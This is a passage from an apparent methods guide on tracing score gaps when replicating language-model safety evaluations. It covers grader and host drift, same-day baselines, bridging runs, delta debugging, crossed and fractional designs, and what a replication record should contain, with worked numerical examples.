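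Testing hosts on a benchmark first, as Jose suggests, would probably catch a fault as bad as this one. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes such a test. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran one OpenAI open model 32 times on a mathematics exam at each of several hosts and found surprising differences. But hosts have a commercial reason to preserve scores on well-known capability tests, so a host could do well on those and still have changed how often the model refuses harmful requests.

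### The grader is part of the instrument

Many teams use a hosted model or classifier as the grader, and it can change in the same ways. When it does, scores move even though the model under test hasn't changed.

The Perspective API, a hosted classifier that rates how toxic a text is, is an early example of a grader that changed over time. Researchers used it before September 2020 to score RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text fragments for testing whether models produce toxic language. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same texts with the API in February 2023. The number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, although its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

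Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds models over time and was then about six months old. HELM had scored each model when it joined, so a comparison between an older and a newer entry could mix two versions of the classifier. After rescoring, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090, and the model rose from 35th to 23rd. Another OpenAI model kept the same score but dropped three places because others moved past it.

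Model graders have the same problem. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published study in which GPT-4 identified hateful tweets. The study did not state which version of GPT-4 it used, so they tried three versions on the same tweets and kept the other steps the same.

| Version | Hateful tweets caught | Flagged tweets that were hateful | Share of all tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82% | 87% | 35% |
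| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41% | 96% | 16% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 62% | 88% | 26% |

The last column follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which are consistent with a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful. If the tweets had been outputs of a model under test, its measured hate rate would have been 35%, 16% or 26%, depending on the grader. The two later versions applied a stricter standard for hate. GPT-4.1, for example, classed an insult aimed at unvaccinated people as toxic rather than hateful because it didn't incite violence or hatred. Evertz and colleagues think a more specific prompt could probably correct this. But if a replicating team replaces a withdrawn grader with its successor and keeps the old prompt, the stricter standard will affect its scores.

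The grader's temperature can also change with the model. Larsen found that Claude, left at its default temperature of 1.0, sometimes gave identical responses different labels. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of that randomness, but Higton and colleagues still saw labels vary on hosted services when models labelled sentences, a task much like grading responses. A team that moves from GPT-4o at temperature 0 to GPT-5 mini has to accept a temperature of 1, so the upgrade changes both the model and the temperature. Collecting several verdicts on each response and taking the majority reduces random errors. If a grader is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three verdicts is right about 97% of the time. Repeated verdicts don't correct a grader that is consistently too strict.

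### Baselines, stored outputs and hand checks

Suppose a hosted model attempted blackmail in 30% of runs in March. In October, a second team adds a sentence to the prompt and measures 12%. The team also reruns the original prompt the same day and gets 22%, so the added sentence accounts for 10 points of the 18-point drop. The other 8 points come from differences between the original set-up and the team's own, including anything that changed between March and October.

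A same-day baseline costs as much as the changed run, but it is worth running whenever the model or the grader is hosted. Even a day's delay can matter. In the LessWrong post's example, a router sends Monday's baseline to a heavily compressed copy of the model and Tuesday's experiment to a better one. Collecting more responses wouldn't fix this, because the router doesn't assign hosts at random. It is safer to name one host and alternate requests between the two conditions, so that any change during the day affects both. The result still describes only the October model, so it remains open whether the March finding was right about the March model.

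If the original team saved its responses, the second team can answer part of that question by scoring them with its own grader. Suppose the March responses, which scored 30% at the time, score 24% with the October grader. The change of grader then accounts for 6 of the 8 unexplained points, and the remaining 2 are probably within run-to-run variation. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text in a comparison for this reason. They found that even mixing old scores for the prompts with new scores for the models' continuations made models look less toxic than they were. Higton and colleagues advise publishing raw responses and as much information about the hosting as possible. But rescoring is impossible if nobody kept the responses, and it can't show how the old model would have responded to a new prompt.

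Using a single grader makes the comparison consistent, but the grader can still be wrong, so someone has to read some of the responses. In eight of the 72 papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, models did all the labelling and nobody checked it. It is most efficient to read the responses on which the old and new graders disagree, since they produce the whole shift in the score. The team should also read a random sample of the rest, because both graders can make the same mistake. If a person reads 100 responses and agrees with the grader on 90, the 95% interval for agreement is about 84% to 96%, which is too wide to rule out a drift of a few points. When harmful responses are rare, a random 100 may include only one or two, so the sample should include extra responses that the grader flagged.

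Baltes and colleagues recommend adding an open model as a baseline, which a team can also use to check the rest of its set-up. If the team runs the same open weights on its own hardware in March and October and the score changes, the cause is probably the grader or the software. If that score stays the same while the hosted model's score changes, the hosted model is the more likely cause. When the research question is about language models in general, the team can use open weights for the whole study. Open weights can't replace the hosted model when the question is whether a particular commercial product is safe, and the largest open models need more hardware than many groups can afford.

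A claim about a hosted model should itself include the date of the test, as in "gpt-4o-2024-11-20, through OpenAI's API on 5 October 2026, attempted blackmail in 22% of runs, as judged by gpt-4.1-2025-04-14." This describes one service on one day, so a later team that gets 15% has not necessarily contradicted it. The undated claim "GPT-4o attempted blackmail in 22% of runs" implies that anyone can check it at any time.

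## Separating several differences that arrive together

A team that replicates a test of a hosted model always runs it on a different date, and most replications differ from the original in several other ways. If the scores differ, the team has to work out how much of the gap each difference caused. Three government institutes faced this problem in late 2024, when they ran the same model on the same mathematics problems and got scores more than 5 percentage points apart.

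### Three institutes, one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the network's first joint test. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on public benchmarks, more to learn how to test a model together than to learn anything new about it. Each team recorded its settings, and the teams' technical staff met weekly.

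On GSM8K, all three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step before answering, a method called chain of thought. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, but the Singapore team reported a score of 89.9% and the US team reported 96.4%.

The teams found the reason their scores differed by sharing their code and logs and reading the transcripts together. Their programs extracted the final answer from responses differently, and the teams had set different token limits for the reasoning. After they debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the UK's was 94.8%.

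The institutes blame parsing and token limits together and don't say how much each contributed, so the 6.3-point rise is a combined effect. They could have separated the two without new model calls by using the saved responses to count each kind of failure among the correct answers that Singapore's software had missed. A response that hit the limit stops in the middle of the working, while one that the parser misread contains the correct answer in a form the code didn't recognise.

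The institutes also compared results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, so a model can fail by inventing one. This time the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found.

| Institute | Examples in the prompt | Chain of thought | Instructions | F1 |
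|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | no | basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | yes | prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The only documented difference between the UK and Singapore set-ups is Singapore's four examples, so the 4.2-point gap between their scores is the best available estimate of what the examples added. The 9.4-point gap between the US and UK scores combines the effects of chain of thought and prescriptive instructions, which the US team had spent extra time tuning for this benchmark. The US and Singapore set-ups differ in all three respects, yet their scores are only 5.2 points apart, presumably because the examples gave Singapore some of the gain that the US got in other ways.

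One more run, with chain of thought and basic instructions but no examples, would have separated the two US changes. The difference between its score and the UK score would be the effect of chain of thought, and the difference between its score and the US score would be the effect of the instructions.

Even the comparison between the UK and Singapore may not isolate a single variable. The exercise used two evaluation frameworks, Moonshot and Inspect, and the table doesn't list which team used which. If the UK and Singapore used different ones, the 4.2-point difference may also include differences in how the software extracts answers. On GSM8K, faults in parsing and token limits changed Singapore's score by more than 4.2 points.

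### A procedure for tracing a gap

Generating new responses is usually the most expensive part of tracing a gap, so a team should begin with the steps that need none.

1. List the differences. Compare the two configurations item by item, including the exact prompts that reached the model. If the original team didn't record an item, keep it on the list as a possible difference.
2. Rescore saved responses. Run the new grader on the original responses. If the two caps differ, cut the longer responses at the smaller cap and grade them again.
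3. Reproduce the baseline. Run the original configuration as closely as possible on the replicating team's own set-up. If the score doesn't match the original within the noise floor, the list is missing something, and switching the listed factors can't explain the whole gap.
4. Make bridging runs. A bridging run is an extra run whose configuration lies between the original's and the replication's. The team switches one factor, keeps it switched, then switches the next, until it reaches the replication's configuration.
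5. Check the suspect from both ends. Switch only the suspected factor in the original configuration, then switch only that factor back in the replication.

Suppose the evaluation of 300 harmful requests scored 18% in the original and 31% in the replication. Both teams used the same weights and prompts, and both graders looked for usable instructions. But the replication team switched from engine A to engine B, raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, raised the token cap from 512 to 2,048 and used a newer version of the grader.

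The team first regrades the saved responses from the original evaluation. The new grader marks 66 of the 300 as harmful instead of 54, which raises the original score from 18% to 22%. The team then cuts its own saved responses at 512 tokens and grades them again, and its score falls from 31% to 24%. The unexplained gap is now 2 points instead of 13, and the team has not had to generate any new responses.

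The engine and the temperature still differ, and their effects may cancel, so the team keeps testing even though chance could produce a gap of 2 points. It reruns the original configuration with the new grader and gets 21%, close enough to 22% to suggest that the list of differences is complete. It then does one bridging run with engine B at temperature 0 and gets 30%.

| Responses | Engine | Temperature | Cap | Grader | Harmful | Change |
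|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | A | 0 | 512 | old | 18% | – |
| Original, regraded | A | 0 | 512 | new | 22% | grader, +4 |
| Bridging run | B | 0 | 512 | new | 30% | engine, +8 |
| Replication, cut at 512 tokens | B | 0.7 | 512 | new | 24% | temperature, −6 |
| Replication, as published | B | 0.7 | 2,048 | new | 31% | cap, +7 |

The effects of the four changes add up to the 13-point gap, and the largest was hidden in the 2-point remainder. The figures for the grader and the cap come from saved responses, so they have no sampling noise. The engine figure is also fairly reliable for these 300 requests, since both runs used temperature 0 and would vary little if the team repeated them. The temperature figure is the least certain because it depends on a single set of sampled responses. Repeating the replication a few times would make it more precise.

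### Halving a long list

If the original and the replication differ in four ways, changing one at a time takes at most three runs in between, but with forty differences it takes up to 39. Software developers have the same problem when a program stops working after thousands of edits. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, automated the search for the cause with a method called delta debugging.

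The old version of the program is the baseline, and the new version is the baseline plus a set of changes. The method applies half of the changes to the baseline and tests the result. If the program fails, the cause is in that half. If it works, the method tests the other half. The method then splits the failing half and repeats the process until one change remains. In an example with eight changes, one of which causes the failure, the search takes five tests.

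Sometimes the program works with either half of the changes alone but fails with both. Zeller calls this interference, which is an interaction in the sense used here. The method then searches each half while keeping all the changes in the other half applied. In Zeller's example, it takes seven tests to find two changes out of eight that cause a failure only in combination. If all eight changes are necessary for the failure, it takes fourteen tests.

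Zeller's own problem involved GDB, a debugging program, and DDD, a graphical program that controls it. The two stopped working together after a new release of GDB. The release had changed 178,000 lines, which the software grouped into 8,721 changes. Rebuilding and testing the program took about six minutes, so testing every change individually would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging took 48 hours, or 20 hours when the software kept changes to the same directory, file or variable together. A single line of text had caused the failure. GDB had started to print "Argument list to give program" instead of "Arguments to give program", and DDD couldn't parse the new wording. A mismatch between output and parser was also one of the two faults behind Singapore's low GSM8K score.

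An evaluation team can halve its list of differences in the same way. Suppose the setups that scored 18% and 31% differ in eight ways instead of four. The team switches four of them and gets 19%, which points to the other four. Two more halvings leave one difference, so the search takes three bridging runs, compared with seven when switching one factor at a time. A score of 25% after the first switch would mean that both halves contribute, and the team would have to search both.

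Halving is riskier for scores than for programs, though. If one of four factors raises the score by 10 points and another lowers it by 10, changing all four would leave the score at 18%, and the team would wrongly rule out all of them. Zeller's guarantee of finding a minimal set of changes assumes that adding more changes never repairs a failure, and opposing effects violate that assumption. Noise adds to the risk because one wrong decision sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. If each of three decisions has a 5% chance of being wrong, the search goes wrong about 14% of the time. The check from both ends would expose most such mistakes.

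Some combinations can't run. For example, the service rejects GPT-5 mini with the original evaluation's temperature of 0.2. Zeller counts such a test as unresolved and tries smaller groups of changes, which are closer to a configuration known to work. A team can also change dependent settings together, such as a model and its chat template, but it then learns only their combined effect.

Halving also works within a single factor. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) applies delta debugging to a program's input to find the part that makes the program fail. If two system prompts differ in a dozen sentences, a team could halve the set of differing sentences in the same way.

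### When the order changes the answer

In the worked case, the team switched the grader first and the cap last. A different order might have given each factor a different share of the total difference if the factors interact. METR has published figures that let readers check whether order matters in a real evaluation.

In January 2026 METR changed both the tasks and the framework it uses to measure time horizons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 of the rest, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also switched frameworks from Vivaria to Inspect. For three models it published the time horizon, in minutes, under all four combinations of task set and framework.

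| Model | Vivaria, old tasks | Inspect, old tasks | Vivaria, new tasks | Inspect, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

OpenAI's o3 gained 25 minutes in total. (METR's main table gives 121 instead of 119 for the last figure.) The table allows two ways of dividing the 25 minutes:

- Framework first: the move to Inspect takes away 16 minutes, then the new tasks add 41.
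- Tasks first: the new tasks add 22 minutes, then the move to Inspect adds 3.

Both calculations are correct. Changing the framework lowered o3's time horizon by a sixth on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. The interaction is the 19-minute difference between these two effects (−16 and +3 minutes). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the order of the changes hardly matters, since no step on either path changes its time horizon by more than 3 minutes.

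The interaction for o3 could also be noise. The 95% intervals for its four time horizons run from 49 to 171 minutes, 39 to 150, 72 to 192 and 73 to 201, and each contains all four estimates. But these intervals overstate the uncertainty in a comparison of frameworks, because they include the variation from sampling different tasks, and both frameworks ran the same tasks. When METR compared the frameworks task by task on the old set, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. METR suspects that these two models were sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. If so, the move to Inspect would have changed several things at once.

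On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes under Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR attributed most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the framework. The results on the new tasks support this, because none of the three models' time horizons changed by more than 3 minutes. The conclusion is weaker for o3 on the old tasks. Anyone comparing an old Vivaria result with a new Inspect result on the same old tasks should expect some models to score lower for reasons unrelated to their ability.

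Publishing all four scores is more informative than averaging the effects over both orders, which avoids choosing an order but hides the interaction between tasks and framework. For o3, averaging gives +31.5 minutes for the tasks and −6.5 for the framework, which add up to 25, but −6.5 isn't the framework's effect on either set of tasks.

For many models, not all four figures are available. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, the largest proportional rise in the update, but METR gives only the first and last combinations, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 has three of the four figures, so its change can be broken down only by switching the framework first and then the tasks. Two older OpenAI models were tested on the new tasks under Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the models, so nobody can now test them under Inspect.

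A team with more than two differences can test for this problem without trying every order. Four differences have 24 possible orders, but the team can switch each factor alone in the original configuration, then switch each one back alone in the replication. This measures each factor's effect when it changes first and when it changes last. If the two figures for the cap are +7 and +6, the order probably doesn't matter much for that factor. If they are +7 and −2, the team shouldn't report a single figure.

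### The case against one factor at a time

Statisticians have criticised one-at-a-time experiments for a century. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) called the common advice to ask nature only one question at a time "wholly mistaken". Critics complain that such experiments miss interactions between variables and waste runs.

Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, illustrates the first complaint with rabbits. An empty hutch produces no rabbits, and neither does a hutch with only a doe or only a buck. An experimenter who tried one animal at a time would conclude that neither animal has any effect.

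The more serious example comes from SKF, which makes ball bearings. Its engineers varied the heat treatment of the inner ring, the design of the cage that keeps the balls apart, and the osculation of the outer ring, which is how closely its groove fits the balls. They tested all eight combinations. The cage made little difference, so the table shows the relative life of the bearings averaged over both cage designs.

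| | Lower osculation | Higher osculation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard heat treatment | 18 | 23 |
| Changed heat treatment | 21 | 106 |

Starting from 18, an engineer who changed each factor separately would measure gains of 5 and 3 and expect about 26 from changing both. Changing both actually gave 106. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades, and Box thinks they missed the improvement because most engineers tested one factor at a time.

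The same experiment illustrates the second complaint. The engineers had planned to test only the cage, with four runs of each design. By crossing the cage with the two other factors, they tested all three in the same eight runs, because every run contributes to all three comparisons. Testing the factors one at a time with the same precision would have taken sixteen runs, four for the baseline and four for each change.

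A crossed design saves just as much in evaluations. Detecting a 5-point change takes roughly 1,000 responses per condition, so testing three factors separately takes 4,000 responses, including the baseline. A crossed design needs 250 responses for each of its eight combinations, or 2,000 in total, and still compares 1,000 responses with 1,000 for each factor. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about four times as many responses as detecting a 5-point effect of one factor, because an interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half the data.

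A replicating team can reply that it only needs to know why two particular scores differ, not the effect of every factor everywhere. The bearing figures partly support this reply. Suppose one laboratory had published 18 and another 106, and their set-ups differed in both heat treatment and osculation. Changing one factor at a time from the first set-up would give 21 and 23, which explain only 8 of the 88 points. With only two factors, the other 80 must come from the interaction. The team would notice this gap because it already had both scores, whereas SKF's engineers did not have the 106 in advance.

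The reply fails when more factors are involved, because the unexplained remainder doesn't identify which factors interact. It also fails when two scores agree only because effects cancel, since there is no gap to trace. Bridging runs can also mislead because the apparent cause depends on the order of the changes. If the path changes the heat treatment first, the steps are +3 and +85, and the team might report that osculation caused nearly all of the gain. If it changes osculation first, the steps are +5 and +83, and the team might attribute the gain to heat treatment instead. A general claim, such as that a larger cap raises the harm rate, needs evidence from more baselines than the two in the dispute.

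Some engineers also defend one-at-a-time tests. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, collected 27 published engineering experiments that had tested every combination of settings and measured 66 outcomes in total. With these complete results, they could simulate different ways of searching for the best settings.

One plan was adaptive. It changes a single factor, keeps the change if the result improves, and moves on to the next factor. The other was an orthogonal array, a balanced selection of combinations that tests many factors in few runs. Both plans used the same number of runs. The table shows the average share of the possible improvement that each plan achieved, first with no noise and then with noise as large as the effects of the factors.

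| Interactions | Adaptive, no noise | Array, no noise | Adaptive, high noise | Array, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100% | 99% | 69% | 75% |
| Moderate | 96% | 90% | 64% | 70% |
| Strong | 86% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Dominant | 80% | 39% | 59% | 35% |

Frey and colleagues conclude that the adaptive plan tends to do better when noise is below a quarter of the size of the factor effects, or when interactions make up more than a quarter of them. The bearings fit this, since an engineer who kept the higher osculation because it gave 23 rather than 18, and then changed the heat treatment, would have reached 106.

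This argument supports one-at-a-time testing when the goal is a better bearing, but less so when the goal is an explanation. Frey and colleagues themselves say that the adaptive plan gives less information about why the result improved. In a replication, the plan could even do harm, because a team that keeps every change that brings its score closer to the published one may reach the right number through two errors that cancel. The three institutes avoided this by reading transcripts to find out what had gone wrong.

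In the same study, interactions accounted for more than a quarter of the variation due to the factors in 31 of the 66 outcomes, and for more than half in 21. The 66 outcomes came from processes such as welding and plasma spraying, with at most six factors, so the proportions may not hold for language models. But they are a reason to test for interactions rather than assume there are none.

Frey and colleagues also cite the statistician Cuthbert Daniel's rule that one-at-a-time plans suit only effects at least four times the standard deviation of the noise. For two runs of equal size, this nearly matches the usual requirement of 80% power, which calls for an effect of 2.8 × √2, or 3.96, standard deviations. For bridging runs of 100 responses and a rate near 20%, the minimum effect is again about 16 points.

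### Choosing between bridging runs and a crossed design

The number of configurations in a crossed design doubles with each additional two-valued factor. These counts include the original and the replication.

| Differences | One path | Each factor from both ends | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 16 | 128 |

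With two differences, a team should nearly always run all four combinations, because this takes only one more run than changing the differences one after the other. Three differences require eight runs. The institutes' SQuAD 2.0 comparison had three differences and covered three of the eight combinations, so five more runs would have completed it.

Testing all four differences may also take less work than the table suggests. In the worked case, only changes to the engine or the temperature require new responses. One set of responses generated with the 2,048-token cap can be cut at 512 and scored by both graders, which covers four combinations. The team already has such a set for engine B at temperature 0.7. Three more sets, 900 responses in total, would complete all sixteen combinations if the old grader is still available.

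Crossing factors is most useful when a team has a specific reason to expect them to interact. A cap matters more for a model that reasons at length, and whether it raises or lowers a harm rate can depend on the grader. Temperature affected only one of the two models in the institutes' later hacking tests. A team that can't cross every factor should cross pairs like these and change the others one at a time.

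*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) used a crossed design to compare prompts. It combined two types of prompt, reasoning on or off, and four temperatures, and gave each of the 16 configurations the same 39 mathematics problems, for 624 tests. This design is reasonable for measuring the average effect of the prompt, which compares 312 answers with 312, but weak for comparing two individual configurations, because one problem changes a score by 2.6 percentage points. With only one answer per problem in each configuration, the study also can't separate run-to-run variation from complicated interactions.

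*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) tested every combination of five two-valued prompt factors on one set of tasks. Four of the factors were manipulative tactics, such as denying reality. This took 32 configurations, whereas a baseline and five single changes would have taken six. The larger design suits the study because real users can combine tactics and the aim was to measure each tactic's average effect across the combinations.

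The analysis has to match the design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes a statistical model with separate terms for the item, the prompt, the temperature, the model, five pairwise interactions among them, and the noise between repeated calls. It treats different agent scaffolds as different prompts. In *Better Bias Benchmarking of Language Models via Multi-factor Analysis*, Powers, Baldini and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for tests of social bias, and say that earlier analyses of these tests compared only one to three factors at a time. Both proposals are for teams that want to know how a model behaves across many conditions, which is the situation Box and Fisher had in mind.

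When the full design is too expensive, a team can run a carefully chosen part of it, known as a fractional design. The price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart. Suppose SKF had run only four of its eight combinations, chosen so that each factor took each value twice:

| Heat treatment | Osculation | Cage | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | lower | new | 18 |
| changed | lower | old | 21 |
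| standard | higher | old | 23 |
| changed | higher | new | 106 |

This example assumes that the cage has no effect on bearing life. The two runs with the new cage average 62 and the two with the old cage average 22, so the new cage appears to add 40, but that difference comes entirely from the interaction between heat treatment and osculation. Testing three two-valued factors in four runs always creates this problem, whichever balanced half of the eight combinations the team chooses.

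A half design that tests four factors in eight configurations is safer than an array that tests seven factors in eight. With four factors, a team can choose the configurations so that no factor's own effect mixes with an interaction between two others, which is impossible with seven. The two-factor interactions still mix with each other. Fractional designs are therefore best for screening a long list of factors when a team expects a few large effects and plans to confirm them with one-change runs.

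A crossed design also takes time, and some combinations may become impossible to run before the team reaches them. If the original model or grader is hosted and has a shutdown date, the team should first run every combination that needs it, as METR did with two of its older models, and leave the combinations that use only open weights until last.

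## Recording the configuration and every departure from the original

To explain a gap between its score and the original, a replicating team first lists the differences between the two configurations, which it can do only if the original team recorded its configuration. Many papers omit the inference engine, although changing only the engine moved one model's score by 16.6 points.

### How much papers record

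Pape and colleagues, who ran those engine experiments, also surveyed what researchers report about their software. They collected more than 35,000 papers accepted from 2023 to 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and used a language model to identify the 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models locally. They looked for a link to code in each of these papers. If the link led to GitHub, they checked whether the repository had a file specifying the software environment, such as a list of required packages.

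| What the paper provided | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No link to code | 2,257 | 25% |
| GitHub repository, now deleted or without code | 460 | 5% |
| GitHub repository with code, no environment file | 1,778 | 20% |
| GitHub repository with code and an environment file | 3,860 | 43% |
| Link to another site, contents not checked | 663 | 7% |

Of the 2,257 papers without code, 820 (36%) named the engine in the text. Another 460 papers had repositories that were empty or gone, and 180 of those named the engine. That leaves 1,717 papers, almost a fifth of the total, with neither code nor the name of an engine.

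Pape and colleagues report that about 63% of the GitHub repositories specified an environment. The share is 68% if the 460 repositories without code are excluded. As a share of all 9,018 papers, it is only 43%, and it would be about 50% even if every unchecked link led to an environment file. A second team with the file may still end up with different software. If the file lists "vllm" without a version number, they will install whichever release is newest that day.

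The researchers say the inference software cannot be reconstructed for the 1,778 papers that lack an environment file. This is a little too strong, since some of those papers may name their engine in the text, and replicators can still email their authors. The survey also covers all kinds of research with open models, so the shares for safety evaluations alone could be different.

### What a record should contain

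A good record lets a stranger rerun the evaluation without asking questions, and helps later readers rule out explanations for a different score. The table below records an invented replication. In March 2026, one team reported that an open model, Larch 8B, gave harmful responses 18% of the time, based on five responses to each of 300 requests. A second team repeated the test in November.

| Entry | Second team's record | What a later reader can rule out |
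|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Larch 8B, revision 4f1c, run on 12 November 2026 | A newer release under the same name |
| Weights | Hash of every weights file | A re-uploaded or further-trained copy |
| Precision | BF16 | Compression of the weights |
| Engine and framework | vLLM 0.13.0, full package list, code commit 91ab | A default or bug that changed between releases |
| Rendered prompt | Full text of all 300 prompts, with token counts | A different template or system prompt |
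| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 1.0, top-k off, no repetition penalty (default), seeds 1 to 5 | Different randomness or a hidden penalty |
| Caps and budgets | 512 output tokens, 41 responses truncated | Answers cut off before the harmful part |
| Hardware | One Nvidia H100 GPU | Another GPU's rounding |
| Benchmark release | Version 1.0, hash of the item file | Edited or replaced requests |
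| Grader | Dated version, temperature 0, full grading prompt | A stricter or more lenient standard |
| Item order | Order of the file, batches of 16 | Different grouping of requests |
| Retries | Up to two after a server error, none after a refusal | Extra chances to comply |
| Exclusions | None | Selective loss of responses |
| Raw outputs and scores | 1,500 responses and verdicts, labelled by request | Mistakes in grading or arithmetic |

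A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Two different files will practically never produce the same hash, so a second team can check that it has the same 16 gigabytes of weights by comparing a few lines of text.

The record should include the rendered prompt, which is the text after the software has filled in the chat template, with the system prompt and turn markers. Publishing the template and requests separately isn't enough, because software can combine them in different ways. The record should also include the token count, which can reveal additions such as Ollama's extra start token.

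Settings left at their defaults are easy to leave out of the record because they may not appear in the team's code. The record should give the value that applied and mark it as a default. If a hosted service doesn't disclose the value, the record can say "not set, service default on 12 November 2026" so that a later reader can look for changes to the default after that date.

Item order matters partly because requests in the same batch can affect each other's rounding. It also matters if something changes during the run. For example, if a grader's host switches to a new version halfway through, and all the requests about weapons come in the second half, the effect of the new version may look like a difference between subjects.

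Retries can change a safety score substantially. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 10% of attempts. If the evaluation script treats a refusal as a malformed answer and makes up to three attempts, the model will comply with 27% of the requests, even though the model is the same and the published temperature, prompt and cap are all correct.

The team should record each exclusion rule and how many responses it removed. Gringras reported the number of observations before and after exclusions, so readers can see that about 4% were removed and judge whether that was enough to matter.

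Some of these entries don't exist for a hosted model, and Pape and colleagues recommend different records depending on how much the team controls. For a company's own service, a team should report the exact model identifier, the date, every setting in the request, and any revision or system fingerprint the service returns. For a routing service, it should also report the routing policy, whether it allowed retries and fallbacks to other hosts, and the host that answered each request. A saved record of the host allowed nostalgebraist to trace the gibberish in R1's reasoning to one company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends recording the state of the model's safeguards (the developer's measures against harmful use). A model tested with these switched off can give very different answers under the same name.

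### The table of differences

The second team's record describes one configuration. A replication also needs a table that compares that configuration with the original, factor by factor. The team marks each factor as unchanged, changed on purpose, changed out of necessity, or unknown in the original.

In the invented replication, the second team wants to know whether a system prompt describing the user as a licensed professional raises the harm rate. The original had no system prompt. The second team does a baseline run without the system prompt and a second run with it.

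| Factor | Original | Replication | Status | Test of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None | One sentence, in the changed run only | Changed on purpose | Baseline 22%, changed run 30% |
| Weights | Revision 4f1c | Revision 4f1c | Same | None needed |
| Temperature and cap | 0.7, 512 tokens | 0.7, 512 tokens | Same | None needed |
| Engine | vLLM 0.13.0, found in the code | vLLM 0.13.0 | Same | None needed |
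| Retries | Two after a server error, according to the authors | Two after a server error | Same | None needed |
| Grader | Dated version, since withdrawn | Its successor | Changed of necessity | Original responses regraded, 18% became 21% |
| GPU | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 | Changed of necessity | Not tested |
| Top-p | Not reported | 1.0 | Unknown | Both runs repeated at 0.95, 21% and 28% |

The sentence accounts for 8 of the 12 points between the published 18% and the new 30%, and the grader accounts for 3. Comparing the two figures directly would credit the sentence with all 12. The remaining point, between the regraded original (21%) and the new baseline (22%), could come from the GPU, from something nobody listed or from chance. Random sampling of responses can easily produce a gap of 2 or 3 points between two runs of this size, so the team has no reason to look further.

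The "Not tested" entry in the GPU row is useful because a third team that later gets 35% can see that nobody has tested whether the GPU matters. An empty cell would leave that team guessing whether the second team had tested it and forgotten to fill in the result.

The most damaging mistake is to write "same" for a factor nobody looked up. The team should mark a row "same" only if it has seen both the original value and its own. Readers usually skip those rows, so a false "same" hides a confound better than a missing row does.

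### When the original left a value out

The original paper in this example omitted the engine version, the retry rule and top-p, and the second team handled each omission differently.

A replicating team can look for the engine version in the original team's code, using the version of the code from around the date of the run because the repository may have changed since. If the script never sets a temperature, the engine's default applied, and for an open-source engine the team can find that default in the release's source code. If the code doesn't specify the engine version, the team can still rule out releases that came after the run.

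The second team asked the authors about retries. Asking for the settings file or the log is better than asking for the value, because people may remember the setting they intended rather than the one the software used. The three institutes that tested Llama-3.1 405B found Singapore's parsing fault by sharing code and logs. Asking the Singapore team would not have revealed it, because nobody there knew about it.

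The original team in the invented study had no record of top-p, so the second team ran both plausible values, 1.0 (which discards nothing) and 0.95. Candidate values could also come from the settings file that the model's developer publishes with the weights, or from the original team's earlier papers. The baseline and the run with the added sentence both need to be done at each value, because top-p could alter the effect of the sentence even if it barely alters the baseline. Here the sentence added 8 points at one value and 7 at the other. The second team still doesn't know the original top-p, but its conclusion about the sentence holds at both values.

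If the two values had given very different scores, the team should have reported both rather than adopting whichever one matched the original score. A match would make it more likely that the original team used that value, but would not prove it, because another unrecorded factor could have moved the score by the same amount.

Running both values of every unknown factor soon takes many runs. Five factors with two plausible values each make 32 combinations, and each combination needs a baseline and a changed run, for a total of 64 runs. The team can start with the factors that have had large effects elsewhere, such as the template, the cap and the grader, and mark the rest as unknown.

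### Writing the plan down first

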